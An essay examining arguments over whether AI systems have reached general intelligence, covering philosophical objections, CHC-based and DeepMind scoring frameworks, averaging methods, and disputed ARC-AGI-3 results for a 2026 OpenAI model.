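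Feser calls the cascade of evidence a "stale appeal to the Turing test", which in his view shows what would lead us to judge a machine intelligent, but not whether it is. This is an unfair description of the evidence. A chatbot can pass a Turing test by charming the interrogator into taking it for a person, but charm doesn't help with an olympiad proof, which examiners mark on whether it is correct. Feser is right in a broader sense, since every tier of the cascade consists of behaviour.

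Feser compares AI to stage magic. However good the trick, we know that the magician's methods produce only an illusion, and he says we know the same about computers. Following the philosopher John Searle, he argues that programs respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. But a program that produces a valid proof really has produced one, whereas a magician who appears to saw someone in half has not done so. If AGI means the ability to do cognitive tasks, a perfect simulation of that ability would be the ability itself. If it means grasping meanings, Feser's objection depends on Searle's argument being right, and test results are irrelevant. One reader of his blog asked him to name something that computers would therefore never be able to do. In his essay, Feser gives no such example and treats any improvement as a more convincing simulation.

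The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous, starts from the point illustrated by Ned Block's look-up table, that an unintelligent system could in principle give all the right answers. He adds that when we judge a person to be intelligent, we don't rely on behaviour alone. We also know that they have a human brain, and usually that they aren't reading the answers off a phone. Similarly, shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look harder once they learn that somebody has been making convincing imitations. Maudlin concludes that it isn't biased to ask for more evidence from a computer than from a person.

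This is a good reason to doubt the fourth step of the argument and ask for more evidence, but Maudlin goes further and says that output alone could never convince him. He answered the objection that a look-up table would have to be larger than the universe by saying that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers at a practical size. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

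In *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in Nature in April 2026, Alfredo Vannacci objects that the claim treats people and models as two black boxes when only the human mind is one. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we can explain what language models do because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text by statistical optimisation. In a later essay, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he adds that a system can be too complex to trace step by step without being mysterious.

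However, knowing what engineers trained a system to do doesn't explain how it does it. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to leave offspring, but that doesn't explain how anyone proves a theorem. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen similarly says that nobody has a detailed explanation of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci would accept that a system was generally intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. No machine could meet this condition, because a machine does only what its mechanism makes it do. By the same reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

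Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on experiments to separate behaviour from the process behind it. In 1964, psychologists reported that pigeons could learn to tell whether a photograph had people in it, even if they had never seen that photograph before. Nobody concluded that the birds could reason flexibly about other matters.

A recent example is Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur predicts human choices better than models designed for the specific tasks. But it often still did so when researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, which suggests that it wasn't using their meaning. Richardson and colleagues cite this as evidence that a model can match people's outputs without matching the process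 that produces them.

The researchers discovered Centaur's weakness by changing the task and examining its output. Well-designed tests of behaviour can therefore reveal much about the process behind it. Critics of the Comment have a stronger case when they demand better tests than when they claim that no test could be enough.

### The premise that carries the dispute

A few critics object to the idea of general or human-level intelligence itself. Alison Gopnik denies that even people have general intelligence, a view that the Comment sets aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the Comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman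 and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns, which a single scale of intelligence cannot describe. This is a problem for the phrase "human-level" but less so for the Comment's definition, because a system can meet it by doing almost all the cognitive tasks that people do, without being ranked on a single scale.

Hardly anyone disputes the second step. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, that we should draw the same conclusions from a machine's behaviour as from a person's. The authors are right that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, but that evidence is enough only because people's abilities tend to occur together. Language models' abilities are uneven, so their expert performance at some tasks is much weaker evidence of what else they can do.

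A fair assessment of a machine would therefore test more of its abilities directly. The Comment's cascade is a list of impressive achievements, but showing that a system can do "almost all cognitive tasks" requires something closer to an inventory of its abilities. Researchers who scored AI systems on one human ability after another concluded that human-level AI does not yet exist. The Comment makes a good case that it is unfair to require a body, independent goals or freedom from error, but it doesn't establish that current systems have the breadth its definition requires.

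### Chess, Go and the AI effect

Defenders of the Comment can also attribute the resistance to it to the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Belkin told Johnson that the subject is emotionally charged because it challenges people's sense of being uniquely intelligent. If this is what drives the critics, they will raise the standard after every success.

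The usual examples are chess, in which the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go, in which DeepMind's programs later surpassed the best human players. Musser writes that after each advance, AI researchers redrew the boundary between people and machines to keep the two apart. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) adds translation and fluent conversation, which people would once have taken as certain signs of intelligence. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) summarises an argument by the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard that someone from 1995 might consider today's AI superhuman, yet GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news.

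*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* also offers a kinder explanation, that people revise their tests because they have learned more about what intelligence is. Chess supports this explanation. Playing it well had seemed to require general intelligence because people who played well could also do many other things. Deep Blue could not do those things, and *AI as IA* (2025) classes it as a superintelligence in one domain that is useless outside it. Its victory showed that a machine could play superb chess without general intelligence, so people had good reason to stop using chess as a test. Denying that Deep Blue played well, or switching to Go merely because machines were still bad at it, would have been evasion.

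Revising a test therefore counts as learning when a machine's success shows that the old test missed part of the ability it was meant to detect, and the new test checks for that part. Requiring a system to identify when it is likely to be wrong meets this standard. Few people thought to require this separately before they saw fluent programs make confident mistakes, but adding the requirement late doesn't make it unfair. A machine could also meet it, and anyone could check whether it did.

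Timing helps rule out the AI effect in some cases. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, Hayes and Ford argued in 1995 that the Turing test was a harmful goal for computing because a successful program would have to "cleverly lie, cheat, and dissemble". Block published his look-up table argument in 1981, and Chollet separated skill from intelligence in 2019. None of them was reacting to the success of ChatGPT. Feser's objection doesn't fit the AI effect either, because it never depended on what machines could do. Its fault is instead that no achievement could count against it.

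Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the Comment weakens the original meaning of AGI. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They say current systems fall short of this standard because the systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. This description applies to the systems of early 2026, and parts of it may soon be out of date. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but this is weak evidence about intelligence, since firms can be slow to adopt even a very capable machine.

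Their charge that the original standard has been weakened is partly right. Legg and Hutter asked for success in many environments, which a list of exam results doesn't demonstrate. But there was never a single original standard, and some early ones were stricter. Marvin Minsky's 1970 list of what machines would soon do included having a fight. Briggs reports that the investment firm Sequoia has since gone to the other extreme, defining AGI as "the ability to figure things out". A looser criterion needs a reason as much as a stricter one does. Chen and his co-authors gave a reason for leaving out physical skill when they pointed to Hawking. The slow progress of robotics would not have been a good reason, because it shows only that the requirement is hard to meet.

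## Scoring AI against the abilities of human cognition

Four months before the Comment appeared in Nature, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provided an inventory of this sort. It divided human cognition into ten abilities and scored two OpenAI models on each. On its scale, where only 100 per cent counts as AGI, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent in total and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

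Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. His 32 co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who later co-wrote the reply to the Comment. Another co-author, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, has written extensively on the theory of intelligence on which the scores are based.

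### A map of human abilities

The theory, usually called CHC, is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns in how large numbers of people score on many different tests. Suppose people who are good at repeating strings of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, but neither skill predicts their vocabulary as well. Factor analysis would group the two memory tests as measures of one underlying ability.

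CHC arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples or finding a path through a maze. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and speed. The top layer is the g factor, which spans all of them.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call CHC the best-supported model of human intelligence and say that almost all the major intelligence tests clinicians give to individuals now follow it, openly or implicitly. They also refer readers to its critics. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already noted that the theory's broad abilities roughly match the subfields of AI research, such as perception, learning and language. But it added that someone who tests a broad ability, instead of a specific task, no longer has a clear definition of what the machine should do. Hendrycks and his co-authors deal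 with this by breaking each broad ability into narrow ones and describing tasks for those.

### From human tests to machine tests

"A Definition of AGI" sets the standard as "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". This means abilities that educated individuals commonly have, not the combined knowledge of all educated people. Physical skills don't count. Neither does economic value, and the paper points out that the iPhone has earned billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

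Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, divided among narrower abilities. For long-term memory storage, for example, four points are for learning associations, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for remembering things word for word.

Some of the tasks resemble tests that psychologists give people. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the subject has to discover an unstated rule by sorting cards and hearing only whether each choice was right. In another task, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside, and the question is whether she is likely to know about the mould. Other tasks target typical failings of language models. The question of how Napoleon won his South African campaign tests whether the model will invent an answer about a campaign that never happened. The memory tasks need a gap in time, so their questions are about an address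 the user mentioned earlier in the day or a film from last weekend.

Test items designed for humans did not always adapt well to AI. One visual task asks for a short video of somebody typing, which no adult could produce without a camera. The knowledge questions include the molecular shape of sulphur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. The authors concede that a score of 100 per cent describes someone who has mastered everything in the test, not a typical graduate. Many well-educated adults would presumably score lower. A machine that scored 90 per cent might therefore be as capable as the people in the definition, yet not qualify as AGI under the paper's scoring.

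### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The table gives each model's points out of ten. The last column shows where GPT-5 lost marks.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Marks that GPT-5 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half of those for culture and current affairs |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of those for finding rules from examples, and all for adapting to feedback |
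| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All for sounds, most for images and half for combining the senses |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | All |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | All for avoiding invented facts, and some for fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | All for visual reasoning and scanning, and some for perceiving and generating images |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | All for speech sounds, rhythm and music, and some for voice |
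| Speed | 3 | 3 | All except those for reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

GPT-5 scores 30 points higher than GPT-4, but ten of those points come from visual and auditory processing, for which GPT-4 got nothing because, as scored, it could neither see nor hear. The largest gain in a single ability was in on-the-spot reasoning, or solving new problems without relying on learned routines. GPT-4's zero for this ability is hard to reconcile with the "Sparks" study, which credited the same model with solving unfamiliar problems in several fields. The discrepancy may arise partly because marks come in whole points, which leaves little room to credit partial success, and partly because the evaluator grades the answers by hand. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that different graders could reach different totals, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

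The zero for long-term memory storage is the most important result. A language model's internal settings normally stop changing when its training ends, so what it reads in one conversation does not change the model. The paper compares this to amnesia, because users have to explain the background again in each new conversation.

Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models, which would show whether this has changed. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September, the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with a range of proposed tests and noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is good evidence that it was not AGI by this definition, but little evidence of how the best models a year later would score.

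ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* reports that Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, gives a 50 per cent chance that some model will score at least 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. According to the same article, the researchers think that learning after training is the only gap that requires a real breakthrough, and they expect ordinary engineering to fix the others. They attribute the weakness in hearing to companies' priorities, since a start-up, Sesame AI, had already overtaken the leading firms, and they note that Anthropic's Claude models invented fewer facts. GPT-5's profile therefore does not show everything AI could do in 2025.

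### What an average hides

A system with full marks for seven abilities and none for the other three has a simple average of 70 per cent. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero reduces this system's score to 0 per cent. A system that scores 70 per cent for every ability gets 70 per cent by either method. The simple average therefore gives the same score to a system that is fairly good at everything and one that lacks three abilities altogether.

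If AGI requires 100 per cent, the simple average and the geometric mean give the same result, because only a system with full marks for everything can reach it. They can differ at a lower threshold, such as Khoja's 95 per cent. A system with full marks for nine abilities and half marks for memory storage has a simple average of exactly 95 per cent, but a geometric mean of about 93. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a system that stored no memories at all could still qualify under the simple average. Hendrycks and his co-authors give this example and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

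"A Definition of AGI" weights the abilities equally to reward breadth, and says that other weights could be reasonable. Changing the weights has a fairly small effect on the total. Doubling the weight of memory storage would lower GPT-5's total from 57 to 52 per cent, and leaving out speed would raise it to 60. Changing the type of average has a much larger effect.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the simple average wrongly lets strengths make up for missing abilities. He uses a family of averages that covers both methods. One raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results and then takes the *p*-th root:

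M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the simple average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati calculates the score for every *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve, which he calls the area under the curve. A system that is equally good at everything has a flat curve, while an uneven system's curve drops sharply as *p* falls.

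By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent, GPT-5 scores 24 per cent, and the imaginary system with three zeros would score a little over 20 per cent. Fourati starts from a simple average of 58 per cent for GPT-5, one point higher than in the current version of the Hendrycks paper.

Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5. The model's zero for memory storage should make this mean zero, but he replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks to prevent that. The millionth is arbitrary, and a billionth would halve the result to 8 per cent. His area under the curve is less sensitive to how zeros are treated, and would still be about 22 per cent with a true zero for memory storage.

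He points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak support, because the puzzles test one kind of ability and there is no reason for percentages on different scales to match.

The case for a stricter average is stronger when it rests on how abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning a job needs durable memory. But a strict average can also be badly misleading. A person deaf from birth could score zero for auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then put their general intelligence at zero too, however high the other nine scores were. Fourati's stricter calculations also apply the geometric mean within each ability, which can understate what a system can do. GPT-5's auditory score falls from about 60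 per cent to nearly nothing because it fails at speech sounds, rhythm and music, even though it transcribes speech perfectly.

Whether a score of zero on one ability should disqualify an AI system depends on what that ability is needed for. A deaf person can learn almost any profession, but someone who retains nothing from one day to the next can learn hardly any. No formula for averaging the ten scores can show which abilities are indispensable, so the evaluator has to choose them and defend that choice separately.

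### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

Google DeepMind's 2023 grid rates performance and generality on separate axes instead of combining them into a single total. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the grid's performance thresholds. A "competent" general system performs as well as the median skilled adult across most tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. AlphaGo counted as a narrow virtuoso system. According to *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), Meredith Ringel Morris, who led the work, and her colleagues thought "competent" was closest to what most people mean by AGI.

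The grid requires competence at most tasks, not all, so a system can have some gaps and still qualify. The grid as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes learning new skills among the tasks for a general system, so GPT-5's gap in memory might still disqualify it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the grid for treating systems as simply narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many different tasks a system has mastered.

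In March 2026, DeepMind researchers including Morris and Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, published a method for scoring AI against human cognitive abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

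This list partly overlaps with the ten CHC abilities. It includes metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking, as a separate faculty, so the method would directly test whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Speed is not one of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, although the researchers still want evaluators to measure it. The list includes control of a body or a robot under generation, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors leave out physical skill.

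To evaluate a system, researchers first give it many tasks for each of the ten faculties. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty and present the ten results as a profile. The profile includes an estimate of the uncertainty because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

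The profile is better suited to ruling AGI out than to confirming it. Burnell and his colleagues say that a clear weakness in any of the ten faculties would show that a system had not matched the generality of human intelligence, but they do not say which profile would amount to AGI. Even if a system scored at the 99th percentile for all ten, and so could match almost anyone in the sample, they would want further scrutiny before drawing a conclusion.

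The paper scores no real system, and its example profiles are hypothetical. It argues that existing benchmarks have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, to help build the missing tests. The prize money was $200,000, according to 吴. DeepMind's procedure is more careful than that of Hendrycks and his co-authors, who do give scores, but ones that depend heavily on a grader's judgement.

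### Which humans?

Each of these proposals compares machines with a different group of people. DeepMind's 2023 grid uses skilled adults, Hendrycks and his co-authors use a well-educated adult, and Burnell and his colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have completed the equivalent of an upper secondary education.

The choice of comparison group can reverse the verdict on a system. Few people in a representative sample are doctors, so a system could know more medicine than 95 per cent of the sample and still know less than any doctor. It would look excellent against the general population but poor against skilled adults. The choice would matter much less for a task that nearly everybody practises, such as recognising a face.

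Burnell and his colleagues justify their choice on practical grounds, saying they want to sample people widely but also learn how systems will cope with real situations that require adult knowledge and some schooling. They say that earlier efforts to measure progress toward AGI, including the one by Hendrycks and his co-authors, lack robust comparisons with human performance. This criticism is fair, because without results from actual adults on the same tasks, the test designers decide what a "well-educated adult" can do.

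Measuring people still leaves a difficulty, because hardly anyone is average at everything. Burnell and his colleagues describe a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be. People who are good at one faculty tend to be good at others, so the real figure would be higher, but such a system would still be a better all-rounder than most people.

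Requiring human-level performance in every ability is stricter than requiring a system to match a typical person. One reason to require it anyway is that a person who is weak in one area can usually get help from others, whereas a claim of AGI is about what one system can do. But anyone who reports that a machine has fallen short of "human level" should say whether most people would have fallen short too.

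### Does a human map fit a machine?

CHC describes how abilities vary together among people, and machines may not follow the same pattern. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite studies in which AI systems' scores on a variety of tests rise with the amount of computing used in training. This resembles the human tendency for strengths to occur together, but it comes from comparing models with one another, and a single model can still have very uneven abilities. GPT-5, for example, has full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage.

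The same question can also measure different abilities in a person and a machine. Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters. Asking which letter is missing from "do_r" tests a child's spelling, but with a model it partly tests access to the individual letters. A similar problem may have affected GPT-5's score on finding rules from examples. ZDNet Korea reports that the researchers thought the model's trouble with visual puzzles might come from failing to see the pattern properly, not from faulty logic. Evaluators can check this by presenting the same puzzle in words.

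*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and when to certify a machine as AGI. The long record of research behind CHC supports the theory but not those decisions.

This objection weakens the claim that GPT-5's score of 57 per cent measures a quantity called general intelligence, but it weakens the individual results less. A system that cannot remember what a user told it yesterday lacks an ability that people have, whether or not memory is a separate factor in machines. CHC is still a useful checklist of human abilities if evaluators test each one directly. Burnell and his colleagues think it likely that some human abilities will prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will have others with no human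 counterpart, so evaluators should also expect the list to be incomplete.

### Notebooks and search engines

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which raises the question of what should count as part of the system. The model can work with very long texts, so its developers can feed it the full record of earlier conversations. It can also search the internet for facts that it does not reliably recall. Hendrycks and his co-authors call these workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness and creates an illusion of generality. They argue that long records take a lot of computation to process, overload the model's attention and are inadequate for work that builds up over weeks. They also argue that searching a database cannot replace a memory that grows with experience.

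People also use notebooks and search engines, and a lawyer isn't considered less capable for looking up a case. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) agrees that the inability to keep learning is a primary bottleneck on the way to AGI, but says that work is now increasingly done by systems that combine a model with memory and tools. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests such systems by giving 2026 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI several kinds of memory, including a full record of past work, a notepad that the model maintains, and software that stores memories and retrieves the relevant ones.

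Hendrycks and his co-authors accept some additions to a model. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings as it gains experience. But their test questions cannot always distinguish such a module from a file of saved notes. In one, the system must repeat a shopping list from an earlier conversation. A model that had saved the list in a file would answer correctly, and it would be odd to give it no marks for storing the list that way.

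Burnell and his colleagues would judge a system by what it does, not how it does it, and would test it together with its built-in tools. They acknowledge the awkward result that a model seems to become more intelligent when somebody builds better software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. They also recognise that some tools defeat the purpose of a test, as when internet access turns a test of historical knowledge into a test of searching. They leave the designers of each test to decide which tools to allow, but insist that human participants should have the same tools as the machine.

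That is a sensible rule, and harder memory tasks would make it more informative. An evaluator could let a system practise an unfamiliar game on Monday, then test on Friday whether it played a new variant better than a system that had not practised. If notes were enough for it to do so, the missing memory would no longer be a reason to deny that the whole system could learn. Otherwise, the test would reveal a weakness that the shopping list did not.

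### Leaked questions

The scores are meaningful only if the system has not seen the answers in training. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that AI companies sometimes inflate their results by training models on material very similar to the tests. They propose rewording the questions or writing new ones of the same kind. This is easier for them than for the makers of ordinary benchmarks because they specify tasks rather than a fixed list of questions. If GPT-5 had memorised the answer about Napoleon in South Africa, an evaluator could ask about another campaign that never took place.

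Burnell and colleagues prefer questions that nobody outside the evaluation has seen, with an independent third party auditing both the tasks and the results. Secret questions are better protected against leaks, but outsiders can't check whether they are fair or measure the intended faculty. The audit is especially important because Google DeepMind designed the procedure and also builds models that would take the test. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations outside the leading AI companies run such evaluations, keep some questions under strict control and replace them continually.

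## GPT-6 Astra and the announcement that the AGI era had begun

On 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, citing GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC Prize's puzzle games. Nobody seems to have scored the model against a full inventory of human abilities before then. If the sudden-recognition view is right, an event like this could have convinced nearly everyone. It impressed many experts, but ARC Prize and several researchers declined to call the model AGI.

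### Why recognition might be sudden

The argument that AGI would be recognised suddenly starts from how fast it could develop. In 1993, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge published an essay on the "singularity", the point beyond which people can no longer predict where technology is going. He expected machines that could improve their own design to set off a runaway process. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quotes him as saying this would probably happen "faster than any technical revolution seen so far". He thought the triggering event would probably surprise everyone, perhaps including the researchers responsible.

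In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses another reason to expect a surprise. People think the gap between a dull person and Einstein is enormous because they mostly compare human minds with one another. On a scale that also includes mice and possible machines, the human range might be narrow. Suppose a mouse scores 10, the least able adult 95 and Einstein 100, and AI gains five points a year. AI would take 17 years to get from the mouse's score to the least able adult's, but only one more to reach Einstein's.

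Both men were writing mainly about machines that surpass people. Bostrom warned that if the crossing took only hours or days, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late to respond. A fast crossing could therefore go unnoticed as easily as it could be suddenly recognised. One demonstration would convince nearly everyone only if the machine's various abilities also reached the human level at about the same time, so that success at one task was good evidence of success at the others.

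Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that people will be able to recognise the singularity only in hindsight. He said that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it. If a quantity doubles every year, the coming year's gain always equals the current total, so every year can feel like the turning point. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that everything has just changed, but an event such as success on a test that experts had accepted in advance could still be convincing.

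### What Brockman and Huang said

Information Age quotes Brockman as saying at the briefing that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. The AGI Society quotes a plainer statement from him: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Brockman considered Astra's ability to operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard particularly important. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said developers had previously had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI to use, and many programs offered no way to build one. He called the new ability "almost this universal connector". This argument is similar to Blaise Agüera y Arcas's argument about language. Both concern breadth, since a single skill gives the system access to many kinds of work,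 but Brockman's gives little evidence of how well the system does that work.

In the same interview, Brockman said that OpenAI had at first expected "this point in time that everyone agrees that is the AGI", but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". Fortune (2026) reported that he also told reporters AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of the one big moment he had originally predicted. So Brockman had given up on the idea of sudden recognition when he announced the AGI era. Siegler noticed that Brockman and Sam Altman were both already describing how the launch might look in hindsight, which nobody could check at the time.

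Altman's prediction was easier to check. According to Axios (2026), he told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

Brockman came closest to giving a criterion when his interviewer asked whether AGI would have to keep learning. He replied that the system's ability to learn from its users and adapt to their needs mattered, and that whether it stored its memories in the model itself or on a scratchpad was a detail. This amounts to judging the whole system, including any scratchpad, but he didn't say how much learning would be enough.

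Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, and OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them. Huang's financial interest doesn't make his claim false, but a three-word post leaves nothing to assess. By then, declaring AGI no longer had any effect under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

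### The test behind the claim

Brockman's main independent evidence was ARC-AGI-3. The ARC tests had gained authority in the industry by then. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC results in the documents they published with their models in 2025.

The tests grew out of François Chollet's 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On his measure, a system scores higher when the tasks differ greatly from what it already knows, and lower the more built-in knowledge and practice it needed.

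ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. The player receives no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. The games draw only on basic concepts that nearly everyone has, such as that of an object, so knowing history or chemistry doesn't help. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. People see each frame as a picture, while a model gets a text description of it.

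The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it uses. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A program that finds the solution after a thousand random moves therefore scores much worse than one that works out the rules and uses them.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this does not mean that every person solves every game efficiently. Live Science misread the claim when it reported that humans "generally score close to 100%". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the estimate is plausible. Participants had about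 ten minutes per game, and the median used as the standard leaves out anyone who failed to complete the level, so the standard is higher than a typical participant's performance.

With the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules and its planned moves in a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even at games that AI could solve. It now reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

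Scores also rose very fast. With the standard harness, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. For this one ability, the scores look much like the rapid crossing Bostrom described. The result also contradicted a prediction by the test's designers.

The number of actions captures only part of Chollet's definition, however. It measures how much experience Astra needed within a game, but not what it had learned beforehand, including from OpenAI's largest training run. Using unfamiliar games reduces the advantage of that training, but does not show that the model became a good learner efficiently. Joscha Bach's complaint that a truly intelligent system should need far less data still stands.

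In December 2024, Chollet also wrote that we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A high score on one benchmark cannot show this, because designers may not yet have thought of the next such task. Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that Astra fails at some "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do". If he is right, Astra does not meet Chollet's criterion, whatever it scores on ARC-AGI-3.

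ARC Prize says it is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. These would be useful to measure, but they aren't easy for ordinary people. If designers could no longer find tasks that most people can do but AI cannot, that would be evidence, by Chollet's criterion, that AGI had arrived.

### Which of the two scores counts

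ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

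OpenAI had argued for the higher kind of score in July, before Astra's release. It found that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, and dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. The model still saw brief notes, but had to work out much of the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products, and any developer can turn them on.

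The case for the lower score is that it allows a fair comparison between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The site admits making the same mistake. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7 and Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

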